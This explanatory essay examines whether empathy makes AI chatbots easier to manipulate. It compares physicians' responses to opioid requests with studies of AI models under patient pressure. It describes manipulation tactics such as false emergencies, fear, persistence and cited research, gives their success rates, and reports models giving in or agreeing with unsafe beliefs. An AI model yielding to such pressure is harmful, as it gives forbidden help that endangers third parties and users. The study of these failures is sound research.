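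*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a more precise way to make a system care. The proposed agent would infer how other agents understand the world, including what they prefer, and then act to fulfil those preferences. The paper illustrates this with a mathematical sketch of agents that act cautiously to minimise others' "ill-being". Such an agent must correctly infer what people want, but it does not have to feel or share their distress. A manipulator can try to corrupt that inference with false information. The paper is a research plan and does not test how the agent would respond to such manipulation.

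### The attack-surface argument

A system's attack surface is the set of inputs through which an adversary can change what it does. The argument that empathy would enlarge it has three premises:

1. An empathic system gives weight to suffering that it perceives.
2. It often cannot verify that the suffering is real.
3. Adversaries can choose what it perceives.

The conclusion is that more inputs can change what an empathic system does than would be the case if it gave suffering no weight.

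A user might ask a chatbot to help him break into his sister's email account because he fears she will kill herself. If the chatbot normally refuses such requests but can make exceptions, its response will depend on what its designers mean by empathy.

A chatbot that only understands feelings would work out that he is frightened, or that he wants to seem so, but this alone would give it no reason to help him. If its goal is to apply the rule, it will refuse, perhaps tactfully. If its goal is to get high ratings from users, it will use its understanding to please him and might give him the instructions.

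A chatbot that values welfare would also consider his sister, who could be at risk of suicide or in danger from him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving him instructions for getting into her account is worth 30 if he is telling the truth and −100 if he is stalking her. Asking the police to check on her is worth 60 if he is telling the truth, since they could reach her sooner, and −5 if he is lying, because the visit would be wasted. Asking the police is better in both cases, so the chatbot can refuse to give the instructions and suggest that he call the police without deciding whether he is honest.

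He could reply that the police have already refused to go. If the chatbot can then only give instructions or do nothing, it should give them if the chance that he is honest is above 100/130, or about 77%. A manipulator can therefore still exploit this chatbot, but only by making it believe false claims about his sister and the alternatives. More desperate wording would help him only if it made those claims seem more likely.

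Suppose instead that a chatbot has an internal signal that rises when the user sounds upset, and it chooses whatever reply it expects to lower that signal. It might give him the instructions, comfort him or end the conversation. His sister has not written anything, so her distress does not affect the signal. He can raise the signal by sounding more desperate, without offering any new evidence.

The first premise is therefore false of a system that only understands feelings. It is true of a system that values welfare, but such a system gives weight to the suffering it believes is real. If displays of distress move a system directly, they affect it whether or not it believes them.

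The second premise is largely true of chatbots, which usually cannot check a story within a conversation. But verification matters less when another response would be good whether or not the story is true. An AI agent with access to records can also check some claims, including whether the person is authorized to make the request.

The third premise is too strong. An adversary chooses his own messages, but not the company's instructions or records held elsewhere. A company could also notice that hundreds of accounts have sent the same story about a sister. Within one conversation, though, the adversary may control nearly everything the model learns about the emergency.

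The argument works best against systems that react directly to distress. For a system that values welfare, the extra risk comes from false claims about who needs help. Much of this risk would remain without empathy, because any system that makes exceptions for emergencies can be fooled by a false emergency. For example, a hospital computer that opens a patient's records when a doctor declares an emergency has no empathy, but a false declaration can still open them. Removing every exception would prevent this kind of deception, but it would harm honest people in real emergencies.

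### Whether empathy might also protect a system

Defenders of artificial empathy can point out that people manipulate AI systems without appealing to sympathy. In the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, appeals to authority and earlier concessions both raised compliance. Persistence was enough to make the agent Ash reset its email account. Removing a model's response to suffering would therefore not be enough to make it safe. Adding such a response could still do harm, since a system could be vulnerable both to appeals to sympathy and to other tactics. The tested models may already respond to suffering to some degree.

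A better reply is that concern for absent third parties can strengthen a refusal. In the email case, the sister's welfare is the main reason not to give her brother the instructions. Concern for her would give a system a reason to protect her even where a system that cared only about following rules might look for an exception. Such concern would also protect people from harmful requests that are truthful, which a check for lies cannot catch.

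People often fail to extend concern in this way, as the experiment with Sheri Summers's waiting list suggests. A system that learns from human responses could copy this bias and favour whoever is speaking. Its designers would need to train it to consider people outside the conversation and test whether it did.

Manipulators can invent third parties too. Someone might claim that a child will die unless the chatbot reveals how to disable a building's alarm, much as Nayirah's testimony invoked babies who were not present. Concern for absent people helps most when it is clear from the request itself who could be hurt. The sister will lose her privacy whatever her brother's motives are, but the only evidence that the child is in danger is the user's claim.

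Understanding motives might also help a system detect deceit. A system that models people well could notice that a supposedly terrified brother has no interest in calling anyone who could reach his sister. It would not need to share his distress to do so. There is little evidence for this reply, since the networks in the attention experiment learned to recognise shuffled data, not lies. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) reports that a related design makes networks more resistant to adversarial attacks by adjusting their attention to reduce the influence of misleading inputs. That may help with corrupted data, but a network can process every word of a false story correctly and still treat the story as true.

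### Empathy as a basis for ethics

The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Empathy is not a good basis for ethics*, objects to relying on empathy even when nobody is lying. She defines empathy as understanding other people's emotions by modelling them and feeling what they probably feel. She argues that this is easier with people who resemble us, whereas ethics should apply to everyone. She credits Paul Bloom, who prefers rational compassion to shared feeling, but says her position goes somewhat further than his.

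Bryson protested against the first Gulf War but did not cry at news of it, because she could not really imagine being a conscript under bombardment in a desert. She did cry after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because as someone from Chicago she more or less knew how New Yorkers felt. Yet she was mortified by how much was spent on memorials to those victims compared with the far larger numbers dying in related wars. She says her ethics rests on reasoning, such as the principle that all lives matter, though she still wants to feel empathy for people.

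An AI system could have a similar bias if it recognised distress more reliably in some people's writing than in others'. Someone who describes her fear fluently in English might get more help than someone who writes a few flat sentences in a language the system handles badly. A skilled liar would benefit from the same bias. Bryson's objection applies most strongly to a system whose emotional response determines what it does, and less to one that values everyone's welfare equally and uses signs of distress only as evidence of who needs help.

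Reasoning does not remove the risk of deception. Even a system that treats everyone impartially can reach the wrong conclusion if it reasons from a false story.

Other sceptics worry that a system could use a better understanding of people against them. *Book review*, a forum post about Graziano's *Rethinking Consciousness*, notes that a model of someone's attention helps in deceiving them as well as in understanding them. A fraudster could use such a system to judge when a victim is becoming suspicious and what would reassure her. Graziano's proposal would then help fraudsters as well as their targets. The first experiment to test it on fraud should therefore measure both how well the system deceives people and how often people deceive it.

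### An experiment that could decide the matter

To find out whether empathy makes a system easier to exploit, researchers would have to build different kinds of empathy into otherwise identical models. They could start with one model, trained to refuse certain requests, and make four versions. The first would receive extra training on unrelated material, as a control. The second would learn to identify feelings and motives accurately. The third would learn to choose whatever leaves everyone affected better off, including people outside the conversation. The fourth would be given an internal signal linked to displayed distress and would learn to reduce that signal.

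Before testing for exploitation, researchers would need to check that the training had worked. The version trained to identify feelings should do so better than the control without giving them more weight in its choices. The version trained to value welfare should help someone who calmly reports serious danger before someone who is very upset about a trivial problem. The version trained to respond to distress should help the upset person first, or at least give in more as the wording becomes more desperate.

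The researchers would then give every version the same borderline requests. They would vary whether the user sounded distressed, whether independent records supported the story, and whether helping would harm a third party. Some requests would rely on authority or persistence instead of distress. The researchers would also need to include genuine pleas that deserve help, because otherwise a model that refuses everybody would appear safest.

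A fixed list of prompts would not be enough, since manipulators change their approach when one fails. The researchers should also pay people for each forbidden answer they obtain, and give them equal time with every version without telling them which one they are using. If the control version gave forbidden answers in 10% of attempts, detecting a rise to 15% in another version would take about 700 independent attempts per version, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

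The attack-surface argument would gain strong support if the version that values welfare gave more forbidden help than the control in response to false pleas, without helping more people whose pleas were genuine. If only the version that responds directly to distress did worse than the control, the problem would be the direct response to distress, not concern for people's welfare. If the version that values welfare resisted false pleas better than the control, especially when a third party could be harmed, the argument would be wrong about the kind of empathy most worth building.

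Part of this would take little computing time to try now. Carauleanu and colleagues trained all three of their models, with five repeats each, in about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. Other researchers could repeat the training, send the original and modified models the same true and false pleas, and allow both to refuse.

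## Clinicians who refuse opioid requests, and AI models in the same role

Doctors often have to decide how to help people whose suffering they cannot verify. In *Effects of Patient Medication Requests on Physician Prescribing Behavior*, McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) showed 192 American primary care doctors a short video of an actor playing a patient with sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve in the back. In half the videos, the patient asked for help with the pain, and in the other half, the patient said that taking one of a spouse's leftover oxycodone tablets had worked amazingly well. Oxycodone is an opioid, a type of strong painkiller that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses.

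Of the 96 doctors who heard about the tablet, 19 (19.8%) said they would prescribe oxycodone, compared with one (1%) of the others. For any opioid, the figures were 66% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017, *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*). Mentioning oxycodone therefore changed which opioid doctors said they would prescribe, but it is less clear that it changed whether they would prescribe one.

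The researchers used a factorial design, varying the patient's race, sex and social class along with the request in every combination, so that they could separate the effect of the request from the effects of the other characteristics. McKinlay and colleagues found that no characteristic of the patient or the doctor affected whether doctors granted a request. In a second scenario, asking for the anti-inflammatory drug Celebrex also had a substantial effect. Every video showed a patient in visible pain, so the experiment tested the effect of asking for a particular drug, not the effect of pity.

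### Why the decision is hard

No test measures pain directly. Scans often show bulging discs in people who have no pain, and can look normal in people who can barely walk. Doctors therefore rely heavily on what patients tell them, and some patients lie to get opioids because they are addicted or plan to sell them. Doctors call this "drug-seeking".

In the sciatica experiment, 21% of the doctors who heard about the oxycodone tablet listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. Yet doctors who listed it were about as likely as the rest to prescribe an opioid (61% against 60%). Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 95 of the doctors who had heard about the tablet. Drug-seeking was raised as a possibility by 52 of them, but only two thought it was the most likely explanation. Most of the other 50 said the patient seemed truthful or the story fitted, and mentioned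 the patient's tone, obvious discomfort and job. One doctor said, "Perhaps I'm gullible, but I believed his story."

A professional actor played the patient. The doctors knew they were watching a video and answered as if the patient were real, so their answers do not show that they are easily fooled. But a good actor can produce the signs they said they trusted.

The label "drug-seeking" is also contested. Fischer and colleagues point out that it has no established definition, and someone with badly treated pain may ask for a drug as insistently as someone who is addicted to it. In 1989 David Weissman and David Haddox called this behavior in pain patients "pseudoaddiction". Drug companies later used the idea, which had little supporting evidence, to encourage doctors to prescribe more opioids. Doctors can therefore be wrong to treat persistence as proof of either addiction or pain.

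Doctors also don't suspect all patients equally. In the sciatica experiment, they listed drug-seeking for 20.3% of white patients and 7.8% of both Black and Hispanic patients, although after adjustment for other factors this difference could be due to chance. Earlier research mostly pointed the other way. Mark Pletcher and colleagues reported in 2008 that American emergency departments gave opioids to 31% of white patients with pain, compared with 23% of Black patients and 24% of Hispanic patients. The doctors in the sciatica experiment also knew the researchers were recording their answers, which may have made them more careful about race.

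Refusing every opioid request would leave honest patients in pain. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among dependent patients after doctors abruptly stopped their opioids or reduced the dose. The warning was not about people asking for opioids for the first time, but it shows that refusal can do serious harm.

Many of the doctors in the experiment looked for a compromise. One would have prescribed a three-day supply of about 12 pills while waiting for a scan. A small supply limits the harm if the patient is lying, so a doctor needs less confidence in the story to justify prescribing it, as with the money on the railway platform. Other doctors would have started with non-opioid drugs.

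### A sympathetic refusal, step by step

To refuse sympathetically is to acknowledge the person's distress, explain the refusal and offer whatever help is permitted. Suppose a warehouse worker who hurt his back lifting a crate three days ago tells his doctor that he is desperate and that only a friend's oxycodone let him sleep.

The doctor first acknowledges the patient's pain. "Three nights without sleep is miserable," she says, "and I can see you're worried about work." She can say this without deciding whether he is exaggerating, and it doesn't commit her to prescribing anything.

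She then tests the strength in his legs and asks about fever, numbness and trouble controlling his bladder. She is looking for a trapped nerve or an infection that would need different treatment, not trying to catch him lying. Examining him before she answers also makes her refusal depend on his condition rather than on how much she likes him.

Next she checks the prescription record. US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. "I look at this with everyone before we discuss this kind of medicine," she tells him. If she checked only the patients who made her suspicious, any prejudice she had would affect whom she checked. She could learn from the record that he collected opioids from another clinic last week, but not whether his back hurts or how many tablets his friend gave him.

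She finds nothing alarming and tells him, "I'm not going to prescribe oxycodone for this. It's unlikely to work better than the other treatments, and it can be hard to stop." Her reason is true, and it concerns the drug rather than his character. In a 2023 trial by Caitlin Jones and colleagues, 347 people with recent back or neck pain took either an opioid or a placebo, and the opioid group had no less pain after six weeks.

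"So you think I'm an addict," he says. "No," she replies. "I'd say the same to anyone with this injury."

She checks that an anti-inflammatory drug is safe for him, then offers it and suggests heat and gentle movement. She also writes a note asking his employer for lighter duties, which deals with his worry about work better than a painkiller would. She arranges to phone him on Thursday, which gives her a chance to find out within days if she has missed something. She tells him to go straight to hospital if his legs go numb or he can't control his bladder.

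The patient's distress can change much of what the clinician does. If he started to cry, she might give him more time or phone him a day earlier. His crying would not change her decision about oxycodone, but a new finding, such as a fracture, might. She can keep to that decision without feeling less sympathy for him, because it never depended on how she felt.

### What refusal does to patients and doctors

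Patients may still resent a refusal. In a 2018 paper, Anthony Jerant and colleagues studied more than 1,300 visits to family doctors. Patients made at least one specific request in 68% of the visits, and doctors granted 85% of requests, according to ECRI's *When Doctors and Patients Disagree, Doctors' Ratings May Suffer* (2018). Refusing pain medication was associated with lower satisfaction, but 2 Minute Medicine reports no such association for refusing antibiotics, X-rays or other imaging.

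The 85% figure covers requests of every kind, so it does not show how often doctors prescribed opioids. The researchers observed ordinary visits and did not assign refusals at random, so patients who were refused may already have been unhappy. The study also could not compare curt refusals with sympathetic ones. Lower satisfaction does not mean that the doctor was wrong. But a clinic that rewards doctors for high ratings gives them a reason to grant requests, and a developer who trains a model on users' ratings gives the model a similar incentive.

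A patient's manner also affects the doctor. Linda Isbell and colleagues had actors play four emergency patients, each in both a calm and an irritable manner. According to UMass Amherst, the actors gave exactly the same medical details each time. *Do irritable patients influence physician judgment?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that 134 emergency physicians felt more anger, anxiety and fatigue, and less empathy, when the patient was irritable. They also thought irritable patients were more likely to be exaggerating their pain. HealthDay (2026) reports that the emotional effects were stronger among doctors who found uncertainty stressful.

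Yet irritability had no significant effect on which tests the doctors ordered, whom they admitted to hospital or what they diagnosed. Doctors can apparently feel differently about two patients and still treat them alike, but this may not hold for opioids. A blood test or a scan can correct the judgement of a doctor who dislikes a patient with a heart problem. A decision about painkillers may depend on whether the doctor thinks the patient is exaggerating, and irritability did change that judgement. The finding also may not extend to pleas, which put a different kind of pressure on doctors.

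In *Self-Reported Practices and Emotions in Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Noncancer Pain*, a survey of German physicians, 43% reported negative feelings when a patient with back pain asked for a higher opioid dose, and about a quarter felt pressure or helplessness. Doctors with such feelings had 1.7 times the odds of prescribing ultrafast-acting fentanyl, which the researchers counted as a breach of guidelines. The survey doesn't show which came first, since doctors who prescribe loosely may also get more requests that upset them. But the result is consistent with some doctors prescribing partly to relieve their own distress. The doctor in the example can instead respond to her discomfort by arranging the phone call.

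### AI doctors under pressure from AI patients

In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models play doctors in text consultations, with instructions to be helpful and empathetic and to follow the guidelines for the case. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played a patient who wanted something the guidelines advised against: an opioid for simple back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine. The patient kept repeating the request over ten exchanges, whatever the doctor said.

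The patient used one of five tactics, and the researchers ran each combination of request and tactic five times. This gave 75 conversations for each of 19 models, or 1,425 in all. Some later papers cite 1,875, the total from an earlier version. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians also rated 95 conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the judges on that point.

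Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did. Across all the models, the AI doctor agreed to 27.2% of requests for opioids, 37.9% for antibiotics and 44.0% for CT scans. A model that refused one kind of request did not necessarily refuse the others. GPT-5 never prescribed opioids or antibiotics but ordered the CT scan 52% of the time. The smaller GPT-5 mini prescribed opioids 56% of the time when asked. Peng and colleagues suspect that models refuse opioids most often because their training text describes the dangers vividly, while the harms of an unnecessary scan are less obvious.

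The table shows how often each tactic succeeded.

| What the patient did | Opioid requests | All three requests |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed fear | 22.1% | 36.1% |
| Treated the matter as already decided | 23.2% | 35.1% |
| Cited friends or other doctors | 24.2% | 35.8% |
| Persisted and challenged the doctor's judgement | 31.6% | 35.4% |
| Cited supposed research | 34.7% | 39.3% |

None of the overall differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more, so smaller ones may exist. For opioid requests, appeals to fear succeeded least often, although that could be chance. For CT scans, they succeeded 50.5% of the time. A scan would address the patient's fear of a brain tumour and an opioid would not, so appeals to fear may work better when the request would address that fear.

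The experiment also didn't include a patient who asked for the opioid without using any of the five tactics, so nobody can tell how much, if at all, any tactic raised the chance of a prescription. Mistral Medium 3.1 might have prescribed the opioid after a single polite request.

The two models that never gave in are the best evidence so far that a model told to be empathetic can keep to a limit. But each was tested in only 75 conversations, so its true rate of giving in could be as high as about 5%. The judges classed all their refusals as appropriate, meaning the doctor addressed the patient's concern and explained the decision or offered an alternative. Peng and colleagues did not measure empathy or the quality of communication, and a thorough but cold refusal could have met the standard.

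A model that refused everybody would also have had a perfect record, because none of the patients needed what they asked for. A fairer test would include patients who should get an opioid, such as someone with a broken hip. All 19 models date from October 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released newer ones.

### Five turns of disagreement

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief. The user first asks about the belief and then argues for it in four stages, citing personal experience, then friends and family, then outside sources such as articles, and finally demanding that the model agree. In one case, about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), a combination that can damage the liver, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns before agreeing with the user.

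Only 5.9% of first answers supported the unsafe belief. After the user appealed to personal experience, 58.5% did, and by the last turn 75.7% did. In 86.8% of conversations, the model agreed at least once. The models usually began with the right advice, so ignorance was not the main problem. The actor who asked for oxycodone had also appealed to personal experience by saying that one tablet had worked. Taking a drug once without harm is weak evidence that it is safe, but many models gave in to it.

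These percentages partly reflect strict marking, which counted an answer as unsafe if it gave the user practical support for the belief, even if it also included warnings. That seems reasonable, since a patient can skip the warning and follow the instructions. When Joy and Farhan shuffled the order of the four kinds of pressure for six models, five gave fewer unsafe answers, though most still failed often.

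The models in *MedPRESS* did much worse than the best models in *SycoEval-EM*, but the results are not directly comparable. Joy and Farhan did not give their models guidelines for each case, and many of the models they tested were small. They also do not report a separate figure for opioids, and none of the four kinds of pressure they used is a plea for pity.

Telling the models to trust their own medical knowledge and ignore the user's later comments, opinions and corrections reduced unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%. That instruction would be dangerous in a real clinic. If the warehouse worker mentioned in his third message that his legs had gone numb, his doctor should change her mind at once. A safe model has to respond to new symptoms without giving in to repeated demands, and the scripts did not test whether the models could do both.

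### What an AI system lacks

An AI system can do some parts of a sympathetic refusal well. It can acknowledge pain and explain a limit at any hour, and it doesn't get tired after the twentieth request. It can also ask about numbness and fever, but it usually can't examine the patient to check the answers, so a patient who knows which symptoms doctors take seriously can falsely claim to have them.

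Most chatbots cannot see a prescription record either. A hospital could connect one to its records so that it could check a patient's history, but a general chatbot that anyone can use with a new account has no patient history to check. It also has no colleague to ask for a second opinion, as an unsure doctor does. When a doctor refuses a patient, the next doctor may have read the first doctor's notes. A chatbot user can open a new conversation and try a sadder story, and the model may have no record of the first attempt.

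The most important difference between the doctor and a chatbot may be follow-up. The doctor can refuse oxycodone on Monday because she will speak to the patient on Thursday and can correct a mistake. A chatbot often never learns what happened next, so it can't discover that it wrongly refused someone. It also can't copy the doctors who would have prescribed 12 pills, enough for three days, because once it has explained how to get around a safeguard, the user can keep using the explanation.

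Peng and colleagues note that most clinical AI works under a clinician who has the final say. They removed this supervision to see how the models behaved alone. Supervision should prevent some mistakes, but it won't prevent all of them, because clinicians sometimes accept a computer's recommendation too readily, and the same patient may pressure the supervisor too.

### Rules for everyone who sends the same message

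Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, offers a partial substitute for knowing the patient. It asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the reply that would be best across the whole group. It says that some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and that others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders mean ill.

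The doctor applied a similar rule when she told the warehouse worker that she would say the same to anyone with his injury. But she had examined the injury, so she only had to consider people whose condition she knew. The model has to consider everyone who could type the same words, unless something like a verified record narrows the group.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, has a more direct rule about pressure. It says the factual content of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. The model may empathise with the reasons for a user's view, but should not change its position just to agree. That rule covers the unsafe beliefs in *MedPRESS*, where the facts were clear. It gives less guidance when the right answer depends on something only the user knows, such as how much pain they are in. The constitution's exercise is more useful in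 those cases.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, had the best record in *MedPRESS*, but it agreed with an unsafe belief at least once in half of its conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in *SycoEval-EM*, but Anthropic released it before publishing the constitution, so its results are not evidence that the constitution works.

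The constitution's exercise can also lead to a kind reply. Suppose a woman writes at two in the morning that her father is dying of cancer at home and crying out in pain. The hospice isn't answering, and she asks how much extra morphine she can give him. Most people who send that message are probably telling the truth, but some will have misread the strength on the bottle, and a few may want to harm the patient. Calculating a new dose for them could kill someone. The model could instead acknowledge how frightening this is and help her find the extra dose that the hospice may already have written in her father's care plan. It could also give her the number of an out-of-hours doctor and tell her when to call an ambulance. That reply would help nearly everyone who sent the message.

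It might still fail her, because the plan may not include an extra dose and the doctor may take an hour to ring back while her father suffers. A nurse with his records could ask what he has already taken and get a prescriber to approve more within minutes. Making the model easier to persuade would not give it those records or the authority to approve a dose. A hospice that uses a chatbot at night could help her more by having a nurse on call to take over the conversation.
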